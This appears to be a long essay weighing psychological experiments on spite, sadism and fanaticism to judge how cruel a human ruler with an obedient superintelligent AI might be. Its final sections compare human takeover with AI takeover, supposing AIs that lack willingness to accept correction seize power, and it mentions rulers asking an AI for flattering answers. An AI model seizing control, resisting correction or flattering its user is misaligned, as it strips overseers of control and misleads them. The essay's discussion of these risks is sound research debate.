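Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald tested for spite in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001). Dictator games cannot reveal spite because they usually don't let people pay to make a stranger worse off. In this experiment, participants placed bets on a computer in groups of four, and the experimenters gave some of them extra money. Each player could then secretly pay to "burn" the others' money, at a price between 2 and 25 per cent of the amount destroyed. Nearly two-thirds did, and together they destroyed about half of everything the group had won.

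Players destroyed an alarming amount of each other's money, but the pattern suggests motives that a ruler with no rivals might not have. Players who had done badly mostly burned the money of those who had done well, especially when the winners were ahead because the experimenters had favoured them. Favoured players burned money more indiscriminately, perhaps because they expected the others to burn theirs.

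In *The pleasure of being nasty*, Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh (2009) gave two players the same amount of money and let each destroy some of the other's without gaining anything. When victims could tell that their partner had caused a loss, players destroyed money in fewer than 10 per cent of decisions. When chance also destroyed money, so that victims couldn't tell whether to blame their partner, players did so in almost 40 per cent.

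In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann (2011) gave pairs of people in Ukraine ten hryvnia each and let each person pay one hryvnia to destroy five of the other's. Each pair played only once, so there was no chance of revenge. About 11 per cent paid when the victim would know who had done it, and about 26 per cent when the victim might blame chance. So some people held back because they didn't want a stranger to know they had done it. A ruler who did not care what his victims thought of him would lack that restraint.

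List's criticism of dictator games applies here too. If offering people only a way to give makes them look kinder than they are, offering them only a way to destroy may make them look crueller. Some players may have pressed the button out of boredom or curiosity, or because they assumed the experimenter expected them to. The money they destroyed also went back to the experimenter, so a player could think of it as saving the university a little money. Nobody in these games suffered more than a small disappointment, and someone who would destroy a stranger's winnings for fun might be horrified at the idea of ruining that person's life.

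Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) found a stranger kind of hostility in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. They ran the same game with 1,120 people in 16 cities. Players in groups of four each had 20 tokens and could contribute any number to a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the group gained but the contributor lost 0.6. After each round, a player could give up one token to make another player lose three.

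In every city, players punished people who contributed less than they did. In some cities, they also punished people who had contributed as much or more, even though those contributions had made the punishers richer. Punishing generous players in this way was rare in Boston and Melbourne but common in Athens and Muscat. It was more common where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker.

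Some of these players were probably taking revenge. Someone who has lost tokens for contributing too little may suspect the most generous players and hit back. Others may have resented people who made them look bad. The differences in spite between cities are unlikely to be inborn, so a large part of this hostility must depend on what people expect from those around them. It might fade in someone who no longer had reason to distrust anybody. But extrapolation would have more to undo if it began with a man from a distrustful society than with one from a trusting society.

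### Enjoying another creature's pain

A player who burns money may be envious or playful, so burning is a poor test of whether people want others to suffer. Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus (2013) looked for sadism more directly in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*. Besides the experiment with blasts of noise, they offered 71 people a choice of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping someone else kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or putting a hand in ice water. Killing meant dropping live pill bugs from cups labelled with names such as Muffin into a coffee grinder that crunched loudly. A hidden barrier kept the bugs safe.

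In one experiment, people chose among unpleasant jobs that included killing bugs, helping to kill them, and cleaning a toilet. About 27 per cent chose to kill the bugs, and another 27 per cent chose to help. People with high scores on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose killing, and the high scorers who chose it reported more enjoyment than those who chose another job. The 27 per cent is not an estimate of how many people are sadists, because many people would rather kill a bug than clean a toilet.

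*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, by David Chester, Nathan DeWall and Brian Enjaian (2019), reports eight studies of 2,255 people. People who scored high on sadism were more aggressive both towards those who had provoked them and towards those who had done nothing. They also enjoyed the aggression more, but only to the extent that they believed the target had suffered. This fits Aristotle's remark that anger is wasted on the dead, and it counts against the hope that such people would be satisfied with victims who could not suffer.

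After being aggressive, however, the high scorers felt worse. Someone who hurts others only to feel good may have a reason to give up cruelty once they understand this about themselves. But Sotala's hater, who gets a moment's relief from each new victim before the fury returns, would take feeling worse afterwards as a reason to find another victim.

Habryka expected people to get bored with cruelty, but Stefan Pfattheicher and colleagues (2021) found that boredom can also make people cruel. For one experiment in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, they showed people either a very dull film or an interesting one, and gave them the chance to shred maggots in a coffee grinder during the film. Twelve of the 67 people watching the dull film put in at least one maggot, compared with one of the 62 watching the interesting film.

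In larger experiments, boredom also led people to destroy other participants' pay. It made even people with low sadism scores more destructive when they had nothing else to do, but affected only those with high scores when they had an alternative. A ruler who lived for ten thousand years might often be bored but would always have other things to do, so on this evidence long life would be most dangerous in someone who already enjoyed cruelty.

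### How little low empathy says about cruelty

The commenter who guessed 1 per cent started from a rough figure of 10 per cent for psychopaths, meaning people who lack empathy, and assumed that only some of them are sadists. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) found a lower rate of psychopathy, 4.5 per cent overall, in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, which combined 15 studies covering 11,497 adults. Most of the studies used questionnaires. The rate was 1.2 per cent with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which many specialists consider the best test.

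Neither figure measures how many people want others to suffer. An assessor using the checklist scores a person on 20 traits, based on an interview and official records, and usually diagnoses psychopathy at 30 points out of 40. The traits include callousness and a lack of remorse, but also charm, lying, impulsiveness and trouble with the law as a teenager. Enjoying other people's pain is not on the list. A reckless swindler can therefore score high without ever having wanted to hurt anybody, and a man who tortures animals may not score high if he is careful and otherwise law-abiding.

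Lack of empathy is also a poor predictor of aggression. In *The (Non)Relation Between Empathy and Aggression* (2014), David Vachon, Donald Lynam and Jarrod Johnson combined the results of many studies and found a correlation of only −0.11. Differences in empathy accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in aggression. The weak link makes sense because an indifferent person hurts others only when it serves some other purpose.

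Low empathy still matters for the argument about rulers because it makes indifference more likely. The commenter proposed judging a person by subtracting their sadism from their empathy, but a person may feel empathy for some people and sadism toward others. A man could be devoted to his children and enjoy the pain of his enemies. If his devotion were stronger, he would score as kind even though his enemies would be no safer.

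People with psychopathy may also be capable of more empathy than they usually show. For *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013), Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched films of hands caressing or hurting each other. The offenders showed less activity than the other men in areas that are active when people have such experiences themselves. When the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference became much smaller. An extrapolation that made a man vividly imagine his victims might produce a response that ordinary life never does. But 18 offenders is a very small sample, and being able to share a feeling doesn't make anyone want to relieve it, as the example of an interrogator who understands his prisoner perfectly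 shows.

In the comments on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka said he had been disappointed whenever he looked into the evidence that some people intrinsically like hurting others or are completely indifferent to suffering. He thought writers on psychopathy were too eager to find a class of evil people. One commenter guessed that about 3 per cent of people, and 5 per cent of men, have blunted emotions, and added that even they may be faintly fond of a person or an animal or two.

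As an extreme case, the same commenter cited criminals who blackmail children online into hurting themselves, demand more each time, and tell one another how much they enjoy it. The commenter also pointed to torturers who have written about their own pleasure. Habryka suspected that a closer look would show that sadism is not the main motive for most crimes of this kind. The commenter, who had read some of the prosecutions, thought that it was. If the commenter is right, the records prove that people with this motive exist, and anyone who claims that everybody is kind underneath has to explain them. The records cannot show how common such people are, because they cover only those who act on the desire and get caught.

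### Counting fanatics

Someone who is neither a psychopath nor a sadist can still want terrible things for other people if an ideology convinces them that the victims deserve it. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* (David Althaus and co-authors, February 2026) gives a rough estimate that 500 million to a billion people, or 6 to 12 per cent of the world's population, are ideological fanatics. It describes fanaticism as a combination of complete certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence.

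No survey measures all three traits together, so one estimate used support for ideological violence as a stand-in, on the reasoning that people who endorse such violence must usually be certain of their cause and hate its enemies. The estimate included perhaps 200 to 250 million Christians and around 400 million Muslims, a minority of each religion. It added between 50 and 400 million extreme nationalists and 5 to 50 million communists and others on the far left, and then allowed for overlap.

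Some of these estimates are based on very little data. Althaus and his co-authors extrapolated from a 2008–2009 survey of 19 African countries to estimate that about 15 per cent of Christians across the continent thought violence against civilians in defence of Christianity could sometimes or often be justified. They found hardly any usable data on nationalists. They rejected an American survey question about whether patriots might have to resort to violence to save the country, because someone who agreed might be thinking of a war.

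Habryka objected that the essay counts people who don't fit its own description of a fanatic as someone who is utterly convinced, treats doubt as evil, and won't change their mind whatever the evidence or opposition. He thought the essay's numbers were at least a thousand times too high for people like that, which would leave no more than about a million of them in the world. He didn't think he had ever met one, which fits his view that most followers mellow when the people around them change.

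One commenter had met Christians who fit the description, and suggested that Habryka moved in unusual circles. Another agreed that 200 to 250 million was too high on the strict definition, but thought that perhaps a quarter of them, at least 50 million people, would meet it. Habryka found that number incredible. Their disagreement depends on how people behave when everyone around them stops agreeing, and neither of them had any data on that.

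Sotala, by contrast, thought the essay described the extreme case because it is the easiest to recognise, and then included milder ones. He asked whether the essay's conclusions needed the stronger claim. Its warnings about war don't depend on how stubborn people are, because those who endorse violence make war more likely even if they could in principle be talked out of it.

This is a fair defence of the essay, but it doesn't help predict extrapolated volitions. A person who supports violence today and would stop after a year among different neighbours is dangerous now, but probably has a benign volition in this respect. Only people who would never give up their hatred matter for this prediction, and we can't tell from the estimate of 6 to 12 per cent how many of them there are. Althaus and his co-authors write that many fanatics can reform, and that the total depends heavily on where one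 draws the line.

Their survey about eternal punishment comes closer to measuring what people want for its own sake. Respondents counted as a cause for concern only if they agreed that we should create hell to punish evil people forever if it did not exist, chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents met all three criteria in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

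The quality of the answers is a serious problem. Althaus and his co-authors questioned 3,082 people but excluded all but 1,084 for failing attention checks or badly contradicting themselves. In Pakistan, only 13 per cent of respondents remained. About half of these agreed that we should create hell, but only about one in ten gave all three answers. Stricter screening left 748 people, whose answers were similar overall but somewhat less punitive. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* also allows that many people may have read the question as little more than a request to express disapproval of evil.

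Careless answers distort a survey most when it measures something rare. Suppose nobody in a group of 1,000 really wants a hell, but 30 people click through the questions carelessly and give what look like sincere answers saying they do. The result will be 3 per cent. If ten other people really do want one, the result will be about 4 per cent, and three-quarters of those counted will have answered carelessly. A survey like this can distinguish 20 per cent from 1 per cent, but it can't distinguish 1 per cent from none.

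### Whether time to think changes the choice

In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak found that people were less generous when they stopped to think, which is some reason to doubt that kindness would survive reflection. They put people in groups of four, gave each person 40 cents, and let them contribute to a common pot, which they doubled and divided equally. People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds. Rand and colleagues suggested that people learn to cooperate in daily life, do it by habit, and notice only on reflection that they could get away with keeping the money.

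Other researchers had trouble finding the effect. In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published *Registered Replication Report: Rand, Greene, and Nowak (2012)*, for which 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments. Among people who obeyed the time limits, those told to hurry contributed about 10 percentage points more. But about two-thirds of the people told to hurry took too long, and when everyone was included, the difference disappeared. People who manage to answer quickly probably differ from those who don't, perhaps because they understand the game more easily or had already decided to contribute, so leaving out the slow ones makes it look as if hurrying increases generosity.

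In *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues (2020) combined 82 experiments with 29,315 participants. They found that intuition slightly increased cooperation overall, but the effect came entirely from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Such instructions, which Caviola and Capraro also used, may change what people think the experimenter wants to see. The other 76 experiments, which used methods such as time pressure or mental distraction, showed no clear effect, so a few more seconds of thought seem to make people neither kinder nor more selfish.

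Some evidence suggests that delay weakens the wish to retaliate. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing, so rejecting a low offer means giving up money to punish the proposer. In *Let me sleep on it* (2011), Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel found that people accepted fewer than 20 per cent of low offers when they answered at once, and 60 to 80 per cent when they had to wait about ten minutes. Ronald Bosman, Joep Sonnemans and Marcel Zeelenberg had found no such change in *Emotions, Rejections, and Cooling Off in the Ultimatum Game* (2001), though their participants waited an hour.

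If the effect is real, it supports Habryka's expectation that hot anger will cool. But these players had been angry for only a few seconds, so the result is less relevant to settled hatred, which Aristotle thought time does not cure.

### The guesses beside the measurements

The table puts the guesses from 2026 next to the figures that come closest to them.

| What the figure describes | Share of people | Source |
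|---|---|---|
| More sadism than empathy, without pressure | about 1% | a commenter's guess |
| Wanting large-scale suffering after reflection | under 5% | a commenter's guess |
| Still valuing others' suffering after reflection | 5–50% | the blogger's guess |
| Psychopathy, by the checklist | 1.2% | Sanz-García and colleagues |
| Psychopathy, by all methods | 4.5% | Sanz-García and colleagues |
| Ideological fanaticism | 6–12% | *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* |
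| Consistent support for creating a hell | 11–25%, by country | *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* |
| Paying to destroy a stranger's money in secret | about 26% | Abbink and Herrmann |

Almost any guess seems to match some measurement, but the matches mean little because the measurements describe different things. The 1.2 per cent figure for psychopathy is close to the commenter's guess of 1 per cent for people with more sadism than empathy, but the psychopathy checklist has no items on sadism.

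The blogger's range is easier to defend if it includes people who want wrongdoers to suffer because they deserve it. The survey about hell suggests that a sizeable minority currently have an extreme form of this wish. But the blogger thought proportionate punishment was fair and worried about people who want suffering for its own sake. Nothing in these experiments supports a figure near 50 per cent for sadism in that sense. Most people in Abbink and Herrmann's game left a stranger's money alone even when they could destroy it cheaply and in secret, and many of those who burned money in other games had motives such as envy. Guesses of 1 per cent and just under 5 per cent both fit the evidence, and nobody has a test accurate enough to show which is closer.

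The debaters also need numbers that the experiments don't provide. Suppose that 6 per cent of people enjoy hurting others today. If one in ten of them would still want to after reflection, and half of those would want more victims as their resources grew, the dangerous group would be 0.3 per cent of the population. If eight in ten kept the desire and all of them wanted more victims, it would be 4.8 per cent, or 16 times as many. Experiments can help estimate how many people enjoy hurting others, but the other two numbers come from the arguments about reflection and about kinds of cruelty.

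Small stakes make the results harder to apply to a ruler. Ethical rules rightly prevent psychologists from giving people a real victim, so they use small sums, loud noises and bugs that survive. These experiments would give misleading results for someone who enjoys shredding maggots but can't bear a child's crying, or for someone who finds the maggots disgusting and the game childish but would happily watch a rival starve.

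The participants also faced pressures that a ruler with an obedient AI would not. They needed money, compared themselves with others, and cared what people thought of them. Without those pressures, most of the burning that Zizzo and Oswald saw would probably disappear. Much of the giving might disappear too, since List's dictators seem to have given partly to avoid looking mean. The experiments don't show which would fall more.

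Hardly any of the participants had to defend their choice or live with it. A better test of considered wishes would introduce the people who had destroyed a stranger's money to that stranger, let them argue about it with people who had refused, and ask them a year later whether they would do it again. If some had grown ashamed, that would be some evidence for Habryka, but any who had thought carefully and wished they had destroyed more would be the people the blogger was worried about.

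## Whether people who gain great power are worse

If a ruler were chosen at random, surveys and experiments would give a rough idea of how kind or cruel the ruler was likely to be. But most rulers have spent years beating rivals for the position. What they did to win may be evidence of their character, and holding power may have changed it since.

### How much selection it takes to matter

Habryka accepts that autocrats are probably worse than average. In the comments under his post *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, he guesses that Putin is more evil than about 90 per cent of people. But he thinks the struggle for power must select mainly for competence. He measures selection in bits, each of which halves the field of candidates. Singling out one person from a country of 134 million takes 27 bits. Reaching the worst tenth of the population takes only a little over three, which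 leaves nearly 24 for competence, ambition and luck.

Three halvings can still matter a lot when a trait is rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy, and that all of them belong to the worst tenth. A ruler picked from that tenth then has a 10 per cent chance of being one of them. The commenter who guessed 1 per cent for the general population also estimated about 10 per cent for rulers, reasoning that psychopaths seek power and often get it.

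Other guesses varied widely. The commenter who thought that about 3 per cent of people have blunted emotions put the figure for dictators at around half. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd (2026) estimates that any one of the people most likely to control a superintelligent AI (ASI) has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of being horrible enough to cause a disaster. None of these guesses drew on measurements of actual rulers.

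Habryka also distrusts the evidence that rulers are monsters, because people nearly everywhere believe that their own leaders are just and their enemies' leaders are evil, and they can't all be right. One commenter advised readers to read biographies and speeches before deciding that a man loves torture, and added that atrocity stories have a poor record of accuracy even when trusted bodies such as Amnesty International endorse them. The same commenter still named Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret-police chief, as someone whose considered wishes might well be terrible. The bias Habryka describes is an equally good reason to doubt lurid stories about foreign leaders and to suspect that one's own leaders are worse than they seem, so correcting for it doesn't clearly make leaders look better on average.

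Several of Habryka's critics thought that the process of gaining power filters out decent people. The blogger who replied to him in May 2026 pointed out that an ambitious person often has to choose between hurting someone and losing an opportunity, so anyone who keeps refusing to hurt people falls behind. Another commenter observed that powerful people inevitably harm or fail to help some of the people beneath them. Most people would find this painful and might avoid power because of it, but someone who didn't care would not be deterred.

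A third commenter doubted that competence and cruelty are separate qualities in a dictator, arguing that a dictator's main skill is preventing his rivals from combining against him, and that Stalin did this by being paranoid. Replying to a similar point, Herd said that people also gain power by seeming trustworthy and cooperative, because they need many others to support them. Both accounts are plausible, and which matters more probably depends on how the person gains power. A party leader in a stable democracy needs thousands of people to trust her, but where the losers of power struggles are killed, someone who won't betray a friend may not survive long enough to become leader.

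### Cruelty as the price of office

Habryka takes from *The Dictator's Handbook* the argument that rulers do cruel things to keep their supporters. How far this applies depends on how many supporters a ruler needs. A leader who needs millions of voters can't bribe each of them, so he does better by providing things they all use, such as roads and schools. A leader who needs only a few hundred generals and officials can keep them loyal with private payments, using money he takes from everyone else. If a kind-hearted dictator spent that money on the peasants instead, a rival could promise it to the generals and replace him.

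Habryka doubts that the ruler in his title enjoys lying, faking elections or getting rid of generals who plot against him. If Habryka is right, giving the ruler everything he wants would be quite different from giving him more power as he is now.

The history of Leopold II of Belgium supports the theory. In Belgium he needed a parliament, and people lived tolerably well. In the Congo, which he owned personally, he needed only a small force of officers and agents, who terrorised the population to collect rubber. A writer who posts as cousin_it uses this case in a debate with Herd, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026), to argue that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them. Leopold's character was the same in both countries, so it can't explain why he treated them differently. But the case is less reassuring about his character, because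 his decency to the Belgians evidently depended on their ability to make trouble for him, and nobody could make trouble for a ruler with an obedient superintelligence.

Herd answers that the atrocities had a motive that would no longer exist, because Leopold wanted rubber and a ruler with ideal technology could make it. He argues that greed and incompetence have caused most of the suffering under dictatorships. In the Soviet region of Ryazan, for example, a party chief promised Khrushchev to triple meat production, and had so many animals slaughtered that production was crippled in later years. Herd also describes Russian nobles who exploited their serfs for money but, he believes, seldom tortured them for pleasure. He admits that everything he knows about late serfdom came from asking AI models, so this example deserves little weight.

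A critic compared Herd's argument to saying that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The critic said that nearly everyone has sexual desires and chances to steal, and that a good person doesn't rape or steal even when it is tempting. Someone who hurts people for a small profit is therefore evil in the ordinary sense, even if he wouldn't do it for nothing. Herd replied that profit would play no part in the situation he was describing. His reply covers money but not pleasure, which the critic had also mentioned. A ruler with all the goods he could use would still have desires involving other people, so he could still have a motive to coerce women into sex.

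### The traits of past dictators

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) make the most detailed case for worrying about rulers' personalities. They call people "malevolent" if they have strongly elevated levels of at least some of the four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: psychopathy, sadism, Machiavellianism and narcissism. Machiavellianism means manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends with little regard for morality. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance with a constant need for admiration.

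People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. Mild forms are common, such as flattering the boss or enjoying a political opponent's embarrassment.

Althaus and Baumann cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as extreme cases. Stalin turned on old friends, gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners and ordered the victims' loved ones to watch. Hitler had the men who tried to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and filmed, and his minister Albert Speer said Hitler watched the film repeatedly. Mao reportedly enjoyed watching torture. This claim comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday that many historians consider one-sided, so Habryka's warning about enemies painted as monsters applies to it. But not every account of a cruel dictator comes from his enemies. Speer, for example, had served Hitler for years.

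If these accounts are even roughly right, some rulers have hurt people in ways that did not help the rulers stay in power. A dictator may need to execute a plotter to frighten the others, but he doesn't need to watch the film of the execution again.

These cases can't show how common such rulers are, because Althaus and Baumann chose them for the scale of the harm. They also warn that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who caused disasters, and overlook them in leaders who did good. Political instability and extremist ideology may explain much of the harm. As evidence that personality matters too, they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev led the same political system as Stalin and held broadly the same Marxist-Leninist beliefs, but did far less damage. Marcus Aurelius and Lee Kuan Yew are among their examples of people who held great power in fairly autocratic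 states and used it relatively well.

Althaus and Baumann cite several studies of living business, military and political leaders, but conclude only that people with dark traits "might even be overrepresented" among such leaders. They mention a 2014 study in which Gallagher and Allen found that American presidents rated higher for altruism were less likely to use military force. They say the evidence that malevolent leaders make the long-term future worse is fairly weak.

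These traits are also unusually hard to measure in a ruler. Psychologists have mostly studied psychopaths in prison, who tend to be impulsive. A callous person with good self-control may never commit a crime that anyone detects, and can lie on a questionnaire. Meeting the person doesn't reliably help. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and Churchill later said that this had been a mistake but that he himself was not wrong about Stalin. Some such statements may have been diplomacy, but they suggest that a ruler's apparent warmth is poor evidence in his favour.

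### Being willing to hurt and wanting to

When the blogger argued that the road to power favours monsters, a commenter objected that he had confused people who hurt others to gain power with people who enjoy hurting others. Gaining power may require hurting others, the commenter argued, but this gives no special advantage to those who enjoy it. Baseball players have to run to get on base, and nobody concludes that people who love running have an advantage at baseball.

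Others thought that sadists do have a slight advantage in gaining power, because people practise what they enjoy. The commenter replied that practice time is limited, and that a baseball player who spends it running will neglect hitting and pitching. Similarly, a sadist may waste effort on crushing a rival who is no longer a threat, and he will find it harder to make alliances once people know what he is like. Someone who wants only power will use his resources more wisely. The commenter accepted a different argument, that sadists may be more common among rulers because more of them seek high office for the opportunities it gives them to be cruel.

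The distinction between wanting to hurt people and being willing to hurt them matters because only the wanting bears directly on a ruler's considered wishes. A ruler who is merely willing will stop when he gains nothing from it. Habryka's critics mostly describe selection for willingness. The secret policeman who never raised a moral objection and the politician who betrayed his friends have shown that they will harm people for a reward.

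A ruler's willingness to do terrible things is still some indirect evidence about him, and how much depends on the reward. A king who expects his enemies to torture him and his children if he falls may do terrible things to survive, and many people who love their neighbours might do the same. He reveals far more if he burns down a village to improve the view from his palace. Suppose the view is worth one unit to him and the fire harms the villagers by 1,000. He must then value their good at less than a thousandth of his own. He could still have a little sympathy, which might be enough to make him benign if he owned a galaxy, but he could just as well have none. Thane Ruthenis thought that the climb to power selects for callousness above all. On this view, the typical ruler is more likely to neglect people than to torment them.

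### What power does to the person who holds it

A person with no wish to hurt anybody could acquire one in office. One of Habryka's critics argued that someone who adopts ruthlessness as a means can come to admire it in himself. Kaj Sotala added that security may make this worse. Habryka had supposed that a seriously disordered mind could not do a ruler's job, because the competition is too fierce. Sotala agreed that someone with an all-consuming hatred would have to control it while rising to power. But a ruler who feels safe no longer has that reason to stay sane, and Sotala pointed to Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea, who became more brutal and stranger as the checks on them disappeared. Some people may seek power so that they can stop restraining themselves.

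Herd predicts the opposite, that secure power "purifies". On his account, the competition and fear that surround power make people worse, and a completely safe ruler would slowly become better. No ruler has ever been that safe. Even Stalin could not prevent his own death, and most autocrats have had to fear a coup. So if a dictator was at his worst after beating his known rivals, that doesn't refute Herd, because the dictator may still have seen plots everywhere. But for the same reason, no historical case could refute Herd, and he says himself that psychology supports his thesis only indirectly.

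Hereditary rulers offer a partial test, since they didn't have to fight for power. The commenter who guessed 10 per cent looked at some who lived under fairly little pressure and judged that about half became pretty good rulers, while the rest served the nobles around them and ignored everybody else. Someone replied that the good king misled by bad advisers is an old story, and one that kings have every reason to encourage. Even if the estimate of one half is right, it is hardly evidence that safety makes people good, though it does suggest that indifference was a more common failing than cruelty.

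Experiments can't settle the matter either, because no experimenter can give someone power that nobody could ever take away. Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt, and cite work such as a 2015 study by Bendahan and colleagues, who linked corruption in leaders to how much power they had and to their testosterone levels.

In the discussion under *Alignment to evil*, a post about authoritarians gaining control of advanced AI, one participant hoped that a permanent dictator would gradually come to care about more people, mainly by talking with his AI. Another pointed out that he would find it hardest to care about people who are hostile to him, and that a dictator has many of them. Ruling might also narrow his concern, because if he can rearrange people's lives like dolls, he may start to think of them that way. Nobody in the discussion had a way of telling which effect would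 be stronger over thousands of years.

### Whether such a person would reflect

Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that such a ruler would reflect much, because people dislike changing their minds. A ruler might not listen to an AI that told him something strange, contradicted his convictions or implied that he was a bad man. Stein-Perlman thought the ruler might not even bother to make himself more intelligent or send probes to settle other stars.

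Habryka replied that a competent leader already understands the value of intelligence and information, and could spend centuries improving himself. Such a leader would be unlikely to want to become stupider, so each improvement would tend to last. Habryka thought a ruler would have to make an effort to stay the same for that long.

Another commenter answered that the ruler could become far more intelligent and better informed without examining his values. This seems right. A chess player can improve enormously without asking whether chess is worth playing, and a ruler who learned physics, strategy and medicine might use all of it to pursue what he already wanted. He might even lock in his present values to protect them. Habryka's reply therefore counts against the idea that the ruler would never change, but it doesn't show that his values would change.

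Gaining power also requires different abilities from examining oneself. One commenter noted that many people very good at winning and keeping power have been awful at philosophy and uninterested in anyone else's well-being. Another thought that narcissists find honest reflection painful. A narcissistic ruler might seek ever more extravagant admiration and believe he was reflecting deeply on how much he deserved it.

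Herd expects the ruler's critics to help. Nobody could threaten him physically, but he would still hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and would almost certainly ask his AI whether they had a point. He would have to request a flattering answer to get one, and would remember doing so, which Herd thinks a person bold enough to seize the world would find weak. cousin_it objects that rulers have always wanted yes-men, and cites the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on its use. An official who wants an AI that never refuses an order may still want the truth from it, so the example is weaker evidence than cousin_it suggests. But Herd concedes that leaders collect flatterers, tend to double down on bad decisions, and may tell an AI to go easy on them.

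A reader of the debate thought that comfort would keep a ruler from becoming wise. People often examine their lives only after something has gone wrong and distractions have stopped working, and a ruler with a superintelligent AI would never run out of distractions. The reader imagined giving the AI to a three-year-old who would face difficulties, or mature mentally, only if the child asked to. Few people would expect that child to become wise, even after many centuries.

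The same reader found a gap in the argument from time. Before the ruler asks his AI to challenge his values seriously, he might do something that ends his interest in the question, such as altering his mind so that he always feels content with himself. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that he asks for the challenge. If nothing ends his interest, the chance that he asks at least once in 300 years is about 95 per cent, which is why a long life seems promising. But if there is also a 2 per cent chance each year that he ends his interest, the chance that he ever asks is only about one in three, even if he lives forever. Extra time hardly helps after the first few centuries. The outcome depends on which is likelier to happen first, and nobody knows that.

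The AI's habits would matter too. One that tended to point out contradictions might draw the ruler into moral argument, while another might tell him, correctly, that he would feel more fulfilled if he took up Confucianism or Scientology. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* raises the concern that a lone dictator would have nobody around him independent enough to argue. Most of the benefit of having equals who disagree might come from going from one person in power to somewhere between ten and a hundred. The paper also includes a guess that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would have AIs build the best possible case for every known set of values and search for new ones. If thorough reflection requires this, a single ruler probably wouldn't do it.

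### Takeover by a person and takeover by an AI

Habryka compared a bad ruler with an AI left to pursue its own aims, and preferred the ruler. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, made a similar comparison and leaned the other way. He thinks current AI systems are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people because their developers reward those traits, while evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans.

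But he was asking about the kind of person or AI that would seize the world, and either is likely to be worse than average. This could reverse the ranking, since AIs could be better than people on average but worse among those that take over. Suppose people's values average 50 on some scale of goodness, with a standard deviation of 10, while AI systems average 70 with a standard deviation of 30, because nobody is sure how they will turn out. If both follow bell curves and only those below 30 would seize power, the people who do so average about 26 and the AIs about 16.

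Davidson thinks this picture overstates the danger from AI, because respect for law and willingness to accept correction do more to prevent a takeover than good long-term goals do. An AI might lack that restraint and still want people to flourish, while a person who seizes control of the world would probably be self-obsessed and callous. Like Habryka, he expects some of that person's bad conduct to stop once power is secure. But he still thinks people are more likely than AIs to do terrible things out of sadism or revenge, and that an AI able to take over would make fewer disastrous mistakes than a person would. His main doubt is that if developers come to reward AIs mostly for completing tasks efficiently, the AIs' goals may leave much of the future without value.

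In the comments on the forum version of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, one reader thought Davidson's own arguments favoured a human takeover. Another thought he was right only if it is fairly easy to give an AI good values, since an AI trained by harder methods might want something much worse. A third objected that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in human extinction, which almost no competent person wants.

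One commenter questioned whether anyone could know that, since past conquerors needed other people. Even Hitler had to keep his inner circle content. The commenter thought Hitler might well have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with beings he liked better. The objector answered that most human desires, including the desire for others to cower, are about other human beings, and that imitations wouldn't satisfy them. The commenter thought AIs could be funnier, braver and friendlier than people, and a dictator might come to prefer them. If so, a ruler's need for company would protect his subjects no better than his need for their labour.

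Davidson's ruler has seized power, whereas Habryka was mainly discussing someone who ends up in control through no one's particular fault. Seizing the world is stronger evidence of bad character than inheriting it or being in office when the technology arrives. Herd doubts that seizing it would always be strong evidence. He thinks a decent person who would normally refuse to take over might agree if a reliable AI said that everyone would otherwise die or live under a permanent tyranny. But an ambitious person would welcome the same advice and might not check it carefully.

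## How much a small chance of cruelty matters, for one person and for a group

Guesses at the share of people, or of rulers, who would still be cruel after reflection range from about 1 to 50 per cent. But whether to let someone take control also depends on how good or bad the outcomes would be, because a small chance of something terrible can outweigh a large chance of something good.

Suppose that a good future is worth 1, an empty universe 0 and a cruel future −*k*. If *k* is 10, the cruel future is ten times as bad as the good one is good. If the chance of cruelty is *p*, giving the ruler control is worth

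*(1 − p) − pk = 1 − p(1 + k)*

The ruler is a better bet than an empty universe only if *p*, the chance of cruelty, is less than 1/(1 + *k*). That chance has to be below 50 per cent when *k* is 1, and below about 1 per cent when *k* is 100.

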